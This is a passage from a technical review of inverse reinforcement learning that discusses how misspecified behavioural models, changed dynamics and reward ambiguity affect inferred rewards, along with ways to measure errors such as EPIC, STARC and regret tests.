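A normalisation that limits $h$ also limits the damage from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. For example, if only one transition can have a reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm.

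In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left this for later work. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A model is $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

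Their analysis also covers small changes to the observed policy, which can matter even at a single junction. If a driver turns left 51% of the time, the softmax with $\sigma = 1$ implies that left is worth 0.04 more than right. If a slight quirk lowers this to 49%, the inferred preference reverses. An error of any size can reverse a weak enough preference. If the driver turns left 95% of the time, though, a fall to 93% only lowers the inferred advantage from 2.9 to 2.6. So a guarantee that covers every possible reward has to allow for large errors, even if the errors are small for many particular rewards.

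### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But they also proved that, in the worst case, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small difference between the person and the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The person follows the model exactly unless their reward has one extreme form, in which case they also strongly favour a very narrow range of numbers. If the observer sees a number from that range, the extreme reward is the best explanation, but the observer cannot infer this from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the observer recorded.

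Their positive result requires the probabilities of actions to respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

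Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the person visits, and $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. Under this condition, improving the behavioural model lowers the limit on the distance between the two sets of weights. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves that limit.

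Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor:

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\beta_{\text{assumed}})(1-\beta_{\text{true}})}\,\big|\beta_{\text{assumed}}-\beta_{\text{true}}\big|$$

The bound is proportional to the error, but it can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ of 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 80. Even a model that assumed people chose completely at random could not have a divergence above $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

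The results of their experiments were much better than this bound. Each of three small grids had a goal near lava, whose reward was unknown, and a safer stopping point worth 1. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In both cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, the simulated landing task, where the unknown was the landing pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players as a group, then blended it with a near-optimal policy to make a series of increasingly accurate models of the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model didn't cause sudden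 failures.

Skalse and Abate criticise the theory on three grounds. First, two sets of weights can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. Second, the proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Third, it's unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the last two points as limitations, and they give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. They also say they can't bound the loss from using the inferred reward without knowing where someone will use it, because new dynamics could amplify a small error.

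The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers nearly any reward, while Hong and colleagues' experiments infer a single number when the form of the reward is already known. Researchers who can justify using a reward with a few weights have some reason to expect that a slightly wrong behavioural model will do limited harm. Researchers trying to infer a person's values as a whole have much less reason to expect this.

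### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Some recent work avoids specifying how people make mistakes and instead assumes a limit on how bad the mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator $k$ a number $\epsilon_k$. They keep every reward under which

$$\max_\pi V_\pi - V_{\pi_k} \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

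so that no demonstrator falls further short of the best policy than the limit allows. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. If the demonstrators cover enough of the task between them, the set can shrink close to the rewards that an optimal demonstrator would have left, even if none of them is close to optimal.

They tested this on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that carried the traveller elsewhere, using demonstrators who each knew how to use only one portal. The error was the gap, under the inferred reward, between the truly optimal behaviour and the best possible behaviour. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored most of the portals.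 In a similar test with a small language model and five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool, the new method ranked the optimal answer above a near-optimal one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

The limits $\epsilon_k$ act as a normative assumption. They rule out the explanation that a driver wants to be late but always chooses the worst actions for that goal, because such a driver would fall as far short of optimal as possible. But the limits have to come from outside the data. A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward, and one that is too loose leaves many wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, and say that better methods for choosing them are needed. The constraints always allow a reward that is the same everywhere, so the method needs another assumption to choose among the remaining rewards.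 It picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

### Information missing from the record

A person can also look irrational because the observer lacks information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A researcher using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, although the data fit equally well with doctors who are always right.

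Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors acted nearly optimally, and estimate how much information would have to be missing for this to be true. Their method first fits one reward to all patients, then holds it fixed and finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that make the doctor's actions look nearly optimal. The total size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

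In simulated navigation tasks where the truth was known, the adjustments had an average size of 1.1 or 1.2 when the record lacked one yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when it lacked two. On real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, ordinary IRL with all the recorded variables matched 63% of the doctors' actions. The adjustments raised this to 89%, with an average size of 5.6. With only the time as input, the average size rose to 13.7. Adding variables that did little to predict treatment left it almost unchanged, at 13.6.

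The method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatment, so with large enough adjustments it could match every action. The 89% figure therefore isn't evidence that the doctors were right. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could read the same mismatch as a measure of medical error, and no one could tell from the data which reading was correct.

### Would more data or computation help?

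Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorems assume unlimited data, so recording more of the same behaviour won't remove the errors they identify. It can make the algorithm more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the model is wrong about a habit, and each trip therefore looks twice as likely under a wrong reward as under the right one. One trip favours the wrong reward by two to one, and ten trips by 1,024 to one.

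Other kinds of data can help. Adding blood pressure to the hospital's records would distinguish the two explanations of the doctors' choices, and demonstrators with different skills can reveal different parts of a task. If the error is in the dynamics, the remedy depends on whose beliefs are wrong. A new road map will fix the problem if the researcher's is out of date, but if the driver believes that a closed road is open, the researcher has to find out what the driver believes, which a more accurate map won't show.

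More computation would let researchers fit more realistic models of people, but it can't help them choose between planner–reward pairs that predict the same behaviour. It is more likely to reduce the planning errors in the neural network used by Shah and colleagues. Those errors led to a loss of about ten percentage points with the optimal traveller. Shah and colleagues expected learning people's biases to become practical as neural planners improved.

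## For which uses must the reward itself be right?

Ambiguity in the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same result. This depends on whether the reward is used to imitate someone, to predict what they will do when conditions change, or to learn what they want. We assume for now that the behavioural model is correct.

### Imitating people and comparing policies

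Imitation doesn't need the true reward, and may not need a reward at all. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared GAIL, which learns only a policy, with their own adversarial IRL (AIRL), which also learns a reward. They tested both on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, and trained them in the environment where the expert had acted. On a task with a four-legged robot, GAIL scored 1,359, AIRL 1,239 and the expert 1,538. On a task with a running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the methods negligible.

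A transport authority may want more than a copy of its drivers. It may want to know which of two ways of routing them would serve them better on the present road map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the paper that introduced GenPQR, contains a theorem about this. Let $V_\pi(s; r)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under reward $r$. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $r$ is any reward that fits the behaviour, then for any two policies

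$$V_{\pi_1}(s; r^*) - V_{\pi_2}(s; r^*) = V_{\pi_1}(s; r) - V_{\pi_2}(s; r)$$

The theorem holds because the vouchers by which equivalent rewards differ add up to the same total, $-h(s)$, whichever policy the driver follows, so they cancel in the difference between two policies. At junction A, for example, always turning left beats always turning right by exactly 1, whether the reward is the destination reward, the turning reward or the logarithm of the policy. The authority can therefore estimate the drivers' choice probabilities with a classifier and use their logarithms to compare policies, without any normalisation.

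The theorem requires that the drivers follow the maximum-entropy model and give every action a nonzero probability, and that the dynamics and discount factor stay as they were in the recordings. Skalse and Abate proved a matching result for Boltzmann rationality. Under the optimality model, behaviour reveals only which policies are best, so it can't be used to rank two imperfect ones.

Even when the conditions hold, the authority has to decide what counts as value, because the recorded choices are the same whether the 27% of drivers who turn right are making a mistake or have reasons that the data don't show. If they are making a mistake, sending everyone left would help them. If they have such reasons, as Rust assumed, sending everyone left would make drivers worse off, because being free to choose is worth $\log(e+1)$, or 1.31, while always turning left is worth only 1.

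### Why equivalent rewards diverge

The vouchers cancel only under the old dynamics. Write $p$ for the old dynamics and $\lambda$ for the new ones. Under the new dynamics, an equivalent reward differs from the true one by some harmless vouchers plus a leftover for each action:

$$\beta \sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s'\mid s,a) - \lambda(s'\mid s,a)\,\big]\,h(s')$$

This leftover acts as a false bonus for each action, equal to the voucher's value at the place where the action used to lead minus its value at the place where it leads now. The voucher is worth 1 at L and nothing at R, so swapping the destinations at junction A creates a false bonus of +1 for turning left and −1 for turning right.

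If the roadworks made drivers miss their turn only one time in 100, the bonus would be a hundredth of that size. But a large enough voucher can turn a tiny change into a large bonus, as with a wrong discount factor.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to, which adds a second ambiguity. Only the average reward over the possible outcomes affects behaviour. Suppose a traffic light is green for half the drivers who reach it. A reward of 10 for meeting a green light and −10 for meeting a red one averages zero, and so does the reverse. If the authority retimes the light so that 60% of drivers meet a green one, the first reward averages 2 and the second −2. People know that drivers prefer green lights, but an algorithm has to be given that as an assumption.

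They proved that if the dynamics change in even one state, none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee that the inferred reward will have the correct optimal policies. Their second theorem uses the distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, where two rewards at distance 1 rank all policies in opposite orders. Under the new dynamics, the rewards that explain any observed behaviour spread as far apart as this scale allows. The same happens if only the discount factor changes, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

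These theorems cover rewards of any size and form. If a researcher can justify a limit on the vouchers, the false bonus is limited too, so the theorems are compatible with the bound Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for small changes in the dynamics.

### The ant that lost two legs

AIRL tries to keep the vouchers out of the reward by learning them separately. Its discriminator scores each step with

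$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \beta h(s') - h(s)$$

where one network learns the reward $g$ and another learns the vouchers $h$. After training, the researcher keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Without this split, the score converges to $\log \pi(a\mid s)$, the reward that fits any policy and merely records the expert's habits.

Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't represent the turning reward. Nor can it hide a voucher that is worth more at L than at R, because that would make one turn at A pay more than the other. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant under these assumptions:

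- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked directly if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every pair.

They tested the method in three settings. In random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true one, and it produced the best policy when they changed the dynamics. A version of AIRL whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right. The point reached the goal consistently only with the state-only reward. With rewards that could depend on actions, it followed its old path into the wall.

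In the third and best-known test, the expert was an ant running forwards on four legs. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They used AIRL's reward to train a new policy for the altered ant, which turned to face the right way and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130, averaged over five runs. GAIL's policy, which had been nearly optimal on the healthy ant, failed to move forwards and scored −59. Training with the true reward gave 316, so AIRL's reward was useful but well short of perfect.

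The comparison with GAIL is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because GAIL's policy was never trained on the new body, whereas AIRL's reward was used to train a policy in a simulator of it. The result shows that a policy that copies a gait copes poorly with the loss of two legs. The maze is better evidence, because there the action-dependent versions were also trained under the new dynamics and still failed.

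Later results on altered ants are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) describes another method whose reward let the disabled ant crawl, but its researchers couldn't reproduce AIRL's published score. *oIRL* (2020) gives AIRL's scores on two other ants, averaged over 100 runs: 134 when one leg was shorter and −12 when all the legs were twice as long.

The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. On the running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. The assumption behind the restriction is also often false. Rawat and Rust point out that it rarely holds in economics, where people's actions directly affect their payoffs. A purchase, for example, costs money whatever happens afterwards. They attribute the success of an AIRL model of Shanghai taxi trips partly to the deterministic road network and partly to the task, which was to match recorded trips rather than predict the effect of a change.

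### Readers who can leave

When rewards depend on actions, knowledge of the setting can sometimes replace the state-only assumption. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applies a version of AIRL to 15 months of data from a platform that sells serialized fiction. At each point a reader can continue, wait for free access, or leave. The problem is also very large, because the state includes the text of the chapters.

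Their method assumes that leaving pays zero, and that a reader who has left gains and loses nothing afterwards. With $\sigma = 1$, these two assumptions determine the vouchers. The score for leaving is $0 + \beta \cdot 0 - h(s)$, and at the optimum it equals the logarithm of the probability of leaving, so

$$h(s) = -\log \pi(\text{leave}\mid s)$$

The share of readers who leave at each point therefore reveals how much the rest of the story is worth to them. Suppose that 10% leave after the first episode and the other 90% read on, while 50% leave after the second. The story is then worth 2.30 after the first episode and 0.69 after the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading the second episode is

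$$\log 0.9 + 2.30 - 0.9 \times 0.69 = 1.57$$

Lee and colleagues found that two main groups of readers, those who pay and those who wait, did most of the reading and made nearly all of the purchases. The model predicted that free access could increase later purchases. According to Rawat and Rust, this is because free access keeps readers who are willing to pay reading through weaker episodes, so the platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

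The assumption about leaving is plausible here but could be wrong. A reader who quits at a cliffhanger may feel frustrated, and one who comes back a month later hasn't really left. *AIRL-Het*, econirl's documentation for a software version of the method, lists further requirements, including a known discount factor and groups of readers who behave differently enough to tell apart.

Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues also checked the model against a field experiment. Lee and colleagues fitted it to the control group, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Todd and Wolpin had made the same kind of check in 2006. Rawat and Rust don't give the size of the errors, but a successful check of this kind is stronger evidence than a good fit to held-out data, because the model has to predict the response to a change. How much it supports the assumption about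 leaving depends on what the experiment changed, because some predictions would be the same even if that assumption were false.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 paper by the economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, who found that predictions can be sensitive to the normalisation, but that important classes of them are not. The voucher argument shows whether predictions about some common changes are sensitive to it.

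| Change | Do all equivalent rewards give the same prediction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for an action rises or falls by a known amount | Yes | Every candidate reward changes equally, and the vouchers still cancel |
| An action disappears and the others lead where they did before | Yes | The vouchers on the remaining actions still cancel |
| The reward for one action falls by a given percentage | Not in general | The cut also shrinks the vouchers for that action |
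| An action leads somewhere new | Not in general | It carries the voucher for its old destination |
| People discount the future differently | Not in general | The vouchers cancel only at the old discount factor |

The second row covers some road closures. The shaping ambiguity doesn't affect the predicted routes if closing a bridge only removes the turn onto it and every other turn still leads to the same place. It might affect them if the closure also makes other journeys slower or less predictable.

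In the first row, the authority must know the amount in the units of the drivers' reward. A new toll of two pounds qualifies only if the data show how much drivers care about two pounds. When every tunnel charges a toll, the data don't show this, so the authority can't predict the effect of abolishing the tolls.

A simulation in econirl's documentation follows the same pattern. It used two groups of readers with known rewards and measured regret, the value lost under the true reward by acting on the inferred one. The largest regret in either group was 0.007 when an action was removed, 0.015 when the reward for an action shifted, and 0.119 when the dynamics changed. The method had the correct anchors, which should in principle have removed the ambiguity. Small estimation errors that resemble vouchers would explain the pattern, since they would matter only when the dynamics changed.

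Researchers can therefore check, before collecting any data, whether their question needs the reward itself. Many questions about prices and removed options can be answered without it, but predicting what drivers would do if a road led somewhere new usually requires it. Such a prediction is only as reliable as the normalisation or the evidence from other environments.

### Learning what someone wants

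The third use is the most demanding. Skalse and Abate, who wrote their paper mainly with this use in mind, say it requires the inferred preferences to capture the person's real ones as faithfully as possible.

A machine that acts on someone's behalf will usually face different dynamics from those in which it observed the person. It may be able to do things the person can't, and may plan further ahead. The transfer theorems therefore apply to it even if the behavioural model is perfect. For example, a commuter's feelings about rain didn't matter for predicting routes, but they would matter to an assistant that could move the journey to a drier hour.

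An experiment can test whether a model of readers predicts their response to a new price. If it does, the model is good enough for that use, whether or not its reward is the true one. When the aim is to learn what someone wants, a correct prediction is only indirect evidence, and experiments can't settle what they want. As the planner–reward argument showed, changing the roads or tolls can't distinguish a driver who wants to be early from one who wants to be late but always chooses the worst plan for being late.

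Researchers can make progress if they already know either a person's reward or the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions, and they concluded that distorted beliefs led to worse play. The rules of tennis make the assumed reward easy to defend. When researchers study a person's values as a whole, the reward is unknown, so they have to decide which of the person's choices were mistakes before inferring what the person wanted.

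## How could one measure which barrier dominates?

One test is to use more computation for planning, keep the behavioural model and the demonstrations the same, and measure the regret (the value lost by acting on the inferred reward). If computing cost is the obstacle, regret should keep falling. If missing science is the obstacle, regret will fall for a while and then level off, and only a better behavioural model or a new assumption, such as a normalisation, will lower it further.

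The floor could be high even for a nearly correct model, since Skalse and Abate showed that mild misspecification can cause large errors. But theirs is a worst-case result, so researchers have to measure the floor in each setting.

### Ruling out a shortage of data

Too few demonstrations can also produce a floor, and they can even make more planning harmful. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an algorithm plans less far ahead than the expert did. If the expert's discount factor is $\beta_0$ and the algorithm uses a smaller one, $\hat\beta$, the loss is at most

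$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\beta)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\beta}|}{2\delta}} + \frac{\beta_0-\hat\beta}{(1-\beta_0)(1-\hat\beta)}R_{\max}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure, and $|\Pi_{\hat\beta}|$ the number of different policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\hat\beta$. The first term is the error from limited data. It grows as $\hat\beta$ rises and the algorithm plans further ahead, because more policies could then be optimal and the algorithm can overfit. Raising $\hat\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the fraction at the front by 100. The second term is the error from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when $\hat\beta$ reaches $\beta_0$.

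Xu and colleagues ran experiments on four kinds of small grid, with an expert whose discount factor was 0.99. The best discount factor for the algorithm was lower than the expert's at every amount of data they tried. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's, so their result is about imitation and doesn't show that a wrong discount factor is safe when the dynamics change.

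A fair test should therefore keep the discount factor and the demonstrations fixed. The planning budget should affect only how accurately the algorithm solves the MDP. Researchers can then repeat the test with more demonstrations of the same kind. If the floor drops, part of it came from a shortage of data.

### A substitution test

In a simulation, the researcher knows both the true reward and how the simulated person makes decisions. This makes it possible to replace each imperfect part of the method with a perfect one:

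1. Generate demonstrations from simulated people who depart from the standard behavioural model in a known way.
2. Infer the reward four times from the same demonstrations, using either an approximate or an exact planner, and either the standard behavioural model or the true one.
3. Change the dynamics and compute the best policy for each inferred reward. Use an exact planner for this step every time, so that it adds no errors of its own.
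4. Measure each policy's regret under the true reward.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results:

| Regret | Approximate planner | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard behavioural model | 40 | 34 |
| True behavioural model | 15 | 6 |

With the standard model, increasing the planning budget would lower regret from 40 towards 34, but not below it. Switching to the true model lowers regret to 15 without any better planning, so missing science is the larger barrier in this example.

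Exact planning alone saves 6 and the true model alone saves 25, but together they save 34, which is 3 more than the sum. Exact planning saves 9 when the model is right but only 6 when it is wrong, because some of the extra accuracy then goes into finding the reward that best fits an incorrect model of the person. The saving attributed to each change therefore depends on which is made first. Averaging over the two orders gives 7.5 for planning and 26.5 for the model. In other cases the gains might overlap, and the combined saving would be smaller than the sum.

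Neither change removes the last 6 points. To find out why they remain, the researcher could add more demonstrations, supply the correct normalisation, or add demonstrations from a second environment.

The result also depends on the planner and behavioural model the researcher starts with. A very crude planner would make computation look like the main barrier, and a very unrealistic behavioural model would make missing science look like the main one, so both should resemble what practitioners use. The true model may also take longer to fit than the standard one, so the researcher should record the computing time of all four versions. Exact planners work only on fairly small problems. For a national road network, researchers can only try several computing budgets and see whether the regret levels off.

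### The closest published experiment

No published study appears to have run all four combinations with a range of biased people. Shah and colleagues came closest with their 12 simulated travellers. They used the same neural network planner whether they assumed a behavioural model or learned one, so that differences in planning wouldn't distort the comparison. Separately, they replaced the network with an exact planner while still assuming the traveller was optimal.

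The table shows the share of the maximum reward that was lost, averaged separately for the travellers with and without noise. The learned model is the one trained on tasks with known rewards.

| Travellers | Network planner, optimality assumed | Exact planner, optimality assumed | Network planner, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 13.4% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| Six with noise | 52.6% | 51.9% | 7.6% |
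| All 12 | 33.0% | 28.1% | 10.5% |

For the travellers without noise, exact planning removed about two thirds of the loss, and learning the behavioural model did not help. For the noisy travellers, learning the model removed most of the loss, and exact planning hardly helped. For two of them, the exact planner did slightly worse than the network. The larger barrier therefore depended on which travellers the algorithm was observing, and the bottom row depends on making half of them noisy.

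Much of the improvement for the noisy travellers didn't require new science, because assuming Boltzmann rationality, a standard model, cut their average loss to 15.2%. But the same assumption raised the average loss for the travellers without noise to 25.4%, so a researcher would have needed to know which kind of traveller they were studying.

The experiment does not combine an exact planner with the true behavioural model, except for the optimal traveller, for whom the assumption of optimality was correct.

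### Measuring cost

Processor-hours measure total computing and roughly indicate its cost, but they depend on the chips and the quality of the code. Wall-clock time measures how long the user waits. Using more processors can shorten the wait but increase the total processor-hours. For example, Katupilla and Lakshminath's Bayesian sampler ran 4.8 times faster on eight processes than on one, so it used about 1.7 times as many processor-hours.

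The number of interactions a method has with the environment doesn't depend on the hardware. However, this count leaves out the computing done between interactions, and it is zero for a method that learns only from recordings.

Any comparison of speed also depends on how well the researchers implemented the slower method. Rawat and Rust describe a case from econometrics. In 2012, Su and Judd reported that a method called MPEC, which treats the equations of the MDP as constraints, was much faster than the usual nested loops. Four years later, other economists showed that the nested version was slower because it solved its inner loop by repeated sweeps, which are slow when the discount factor is close to 1. With a faster solver there, the two methods took about the same time, and the nested one was quicker on large samples.

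Measures of compute are most useful alongside a measure of correctness. Tran and colleagues, for instance, reported the running time of their multi-agent method and its regret under new dynamics.

### Why held-out fit isn't enough

Held-out fit is how well an inferred reward predicts recorded behaviour that the algorithm hasn't seen. Calculating it takes little computation and doesn't require the true reward. A poor fit shows that something is wrong, but held-out fit can't confirm that a reward is right, because all equivalent rewards, including the logarithm of the policy, get the same score on any recordings from that environment.

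In Shah and colleagues' test mazes, the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved. The network that didn't start from an optimal planner predicted 72.4% of the optimal traveller's moves, even though its reward was useless. The method with the exact planner had a nearly perfect reward but predicted only 25.7%. Anyone choosing between them by how well they predicted moves would have picked the useless reward. Part of the explanation is that many squares have several equally good moves, which makes the exact choice hard to predict. The network had also learned a planner along with its reward, and the two could predict well together even though the reward was wrong.

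One could also train a policy on the inferred reward and score it by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a low score may mean either that the inferred reward is wrong or that the policy training failed. This is a serious fault here, because the test is supposed to separate those two barriers. A high score can also mislead. Suppose someone prefers place A to B and B to C, but the algorithm infers that they prefer A to C and C to B. The policy will correctly go to A, but if A closes, it will go to C even though the person prefers B.

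Results also depend on which policy is tested. When Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL in a maze, the policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, because the rewards were adequate only for the places the original policies visited.

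### Distances between rewards

Researchers who know the true reward can compare it directly with the inferred one, but the numerical difference between the two is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing which policies are better. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs differ very little, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), avoids both problems. It first removes any shaping, using averages over a random action $A$ and two independent random states, $S$ and $S'$:

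$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\beta R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \beta R(S,A,S')\big]$$

A voucher that the driver hands back on leaving $s$ lowers the reward for every action there by the same amount. It lowers the average reward there equally, so subtracting the average cancels it. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of possible moves, and turns it into a distance:

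$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance sets an upper bound on the regret of the best policy for the inferred reward, even under new dynamics, as long as the sample covers the moves that the best policies would make.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which moves are sampled, which is a weakness in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on it failed. Yet its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when they sampled moves from an expert, who never went near that spot. With a mixture of expert and random moves, the distance was 0.397. Sampling very widely causes a different problem, because EPIC then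 scores the inferred reward on moves that were not in its training data. The reward's values may be inaccurate there, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that take the dynamics into account. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version picks a reference policy $\pi$ and adjusts each reward by the values $V_\pi$ that this policy would have under it:

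$$c(R)(s,a) = E_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V_\pi(s) + \beta V_\pi(s')\big]$$

The average is over the places the action can really lead to. Dividing each adjusted reward by its overall size removes differences of scale, and half the distance between the results runs from 0 to 1:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

At junction A, suppose the reference policy turns left half the time and there is no discounting. Under the destination reward, L is worth 1, R is worth 0 and the junction is worth ½. The adjusted reward is therefore 0 − ½ + 1 = ½ for turning left and −½ for turning right. The turning reward gives 1 − ½ + 0 = ½ for left and −½ for right, so the distance is 0. After the roadworks swap the destinations, the destination reward gives −½ for left and ½ for right, while the turning reward gives the same values as before, so the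 distance rises to 1, the maximum. A researcher who cares about transfer should therefore use the dynamics of the new environment.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state MDPs, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

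Estimates can be much less accurate when states are continuous. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but they estimated it at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. They think this happened because sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The method still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but a researcher looking for a floor could mistake the noise for an error in the reward.

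### Regret under changed dynamics

For a transport authority planning to rebuild a junction, regret under the new dynamics is the most direct measure, because it is the value the authority would lose by relying on the inferred reward. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward and solving a new planning problem for every change.

The result also depends on which changes the researcher tests. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment where actions have no effect. All policies are equally good there, so even a completely wrong reward has zero regret. The test should include several changes that the authority might make, and some that would distinguish between rewards that were equivalent on the old map.

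### Measuring with real people

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so researchers can't calculate regret or how far an inferred reward is from the true one. They can still test the inferred reward's predictions. In a field experiment, they can fit a reward to the control group and use it to predict how the treatment group will respond, as Todd and Wolpin did, and later Lee and colleagues.

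The same design could help separate the two barriers. Researchers would repeat the fit with more computation for planning, with a better behavioural model, and with both, then see which change improved the prediction most. Because they don't have the true model, this would measure only the gains from existing models. To test the normalisation too, they would need a treatment for which equivalent rewards lead to different predictions, which rules out a new toll whose value to drivers is known.

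Another test uses the behaviour of the same people before and after a change in their environment. Researchers can fit one reward to both periods and compare it with separate rewards for each. If the single reward fits much worse, even with accurate planning and plenty of data, either the behavioural model is wrong or people's preferences have changed.

Experimenters can also assign the reward themselves. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports a study in which 101 people recruited online helped a robot learn preferences. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate the robot's regret, averaged over the rewards it still considered possible. With an assigned reward, researchers can run the full substitution test except for the step that uses the true behavioural model, which remains unknown. But people may plan differently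 in a short paid task than they do in their own lives.

Asking people what they want is another check. An authority could ask drivers how much they would pay to save ten minutes and compare the answers with the inferred reward. Agreement would be some evidence for both, because mistakes in answering questions needn't match mistakes in the behavioural model, but disagreement wouldn't show which is wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest a similar check of whether different methods or datasets lead to similar rewards. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the methods assume the maximum-entropy model, because they could all be wrong in the same way.

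## What limited the systems that have been deployed?

Few organisations have published accounts of using IRL outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that the largest published real-world application was at Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues wanted to suggest the routes people would choose for themselves, weighing travel time against distance, hills, road surfaces and other things travellers care about.

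### Fitting the world's roads into memory

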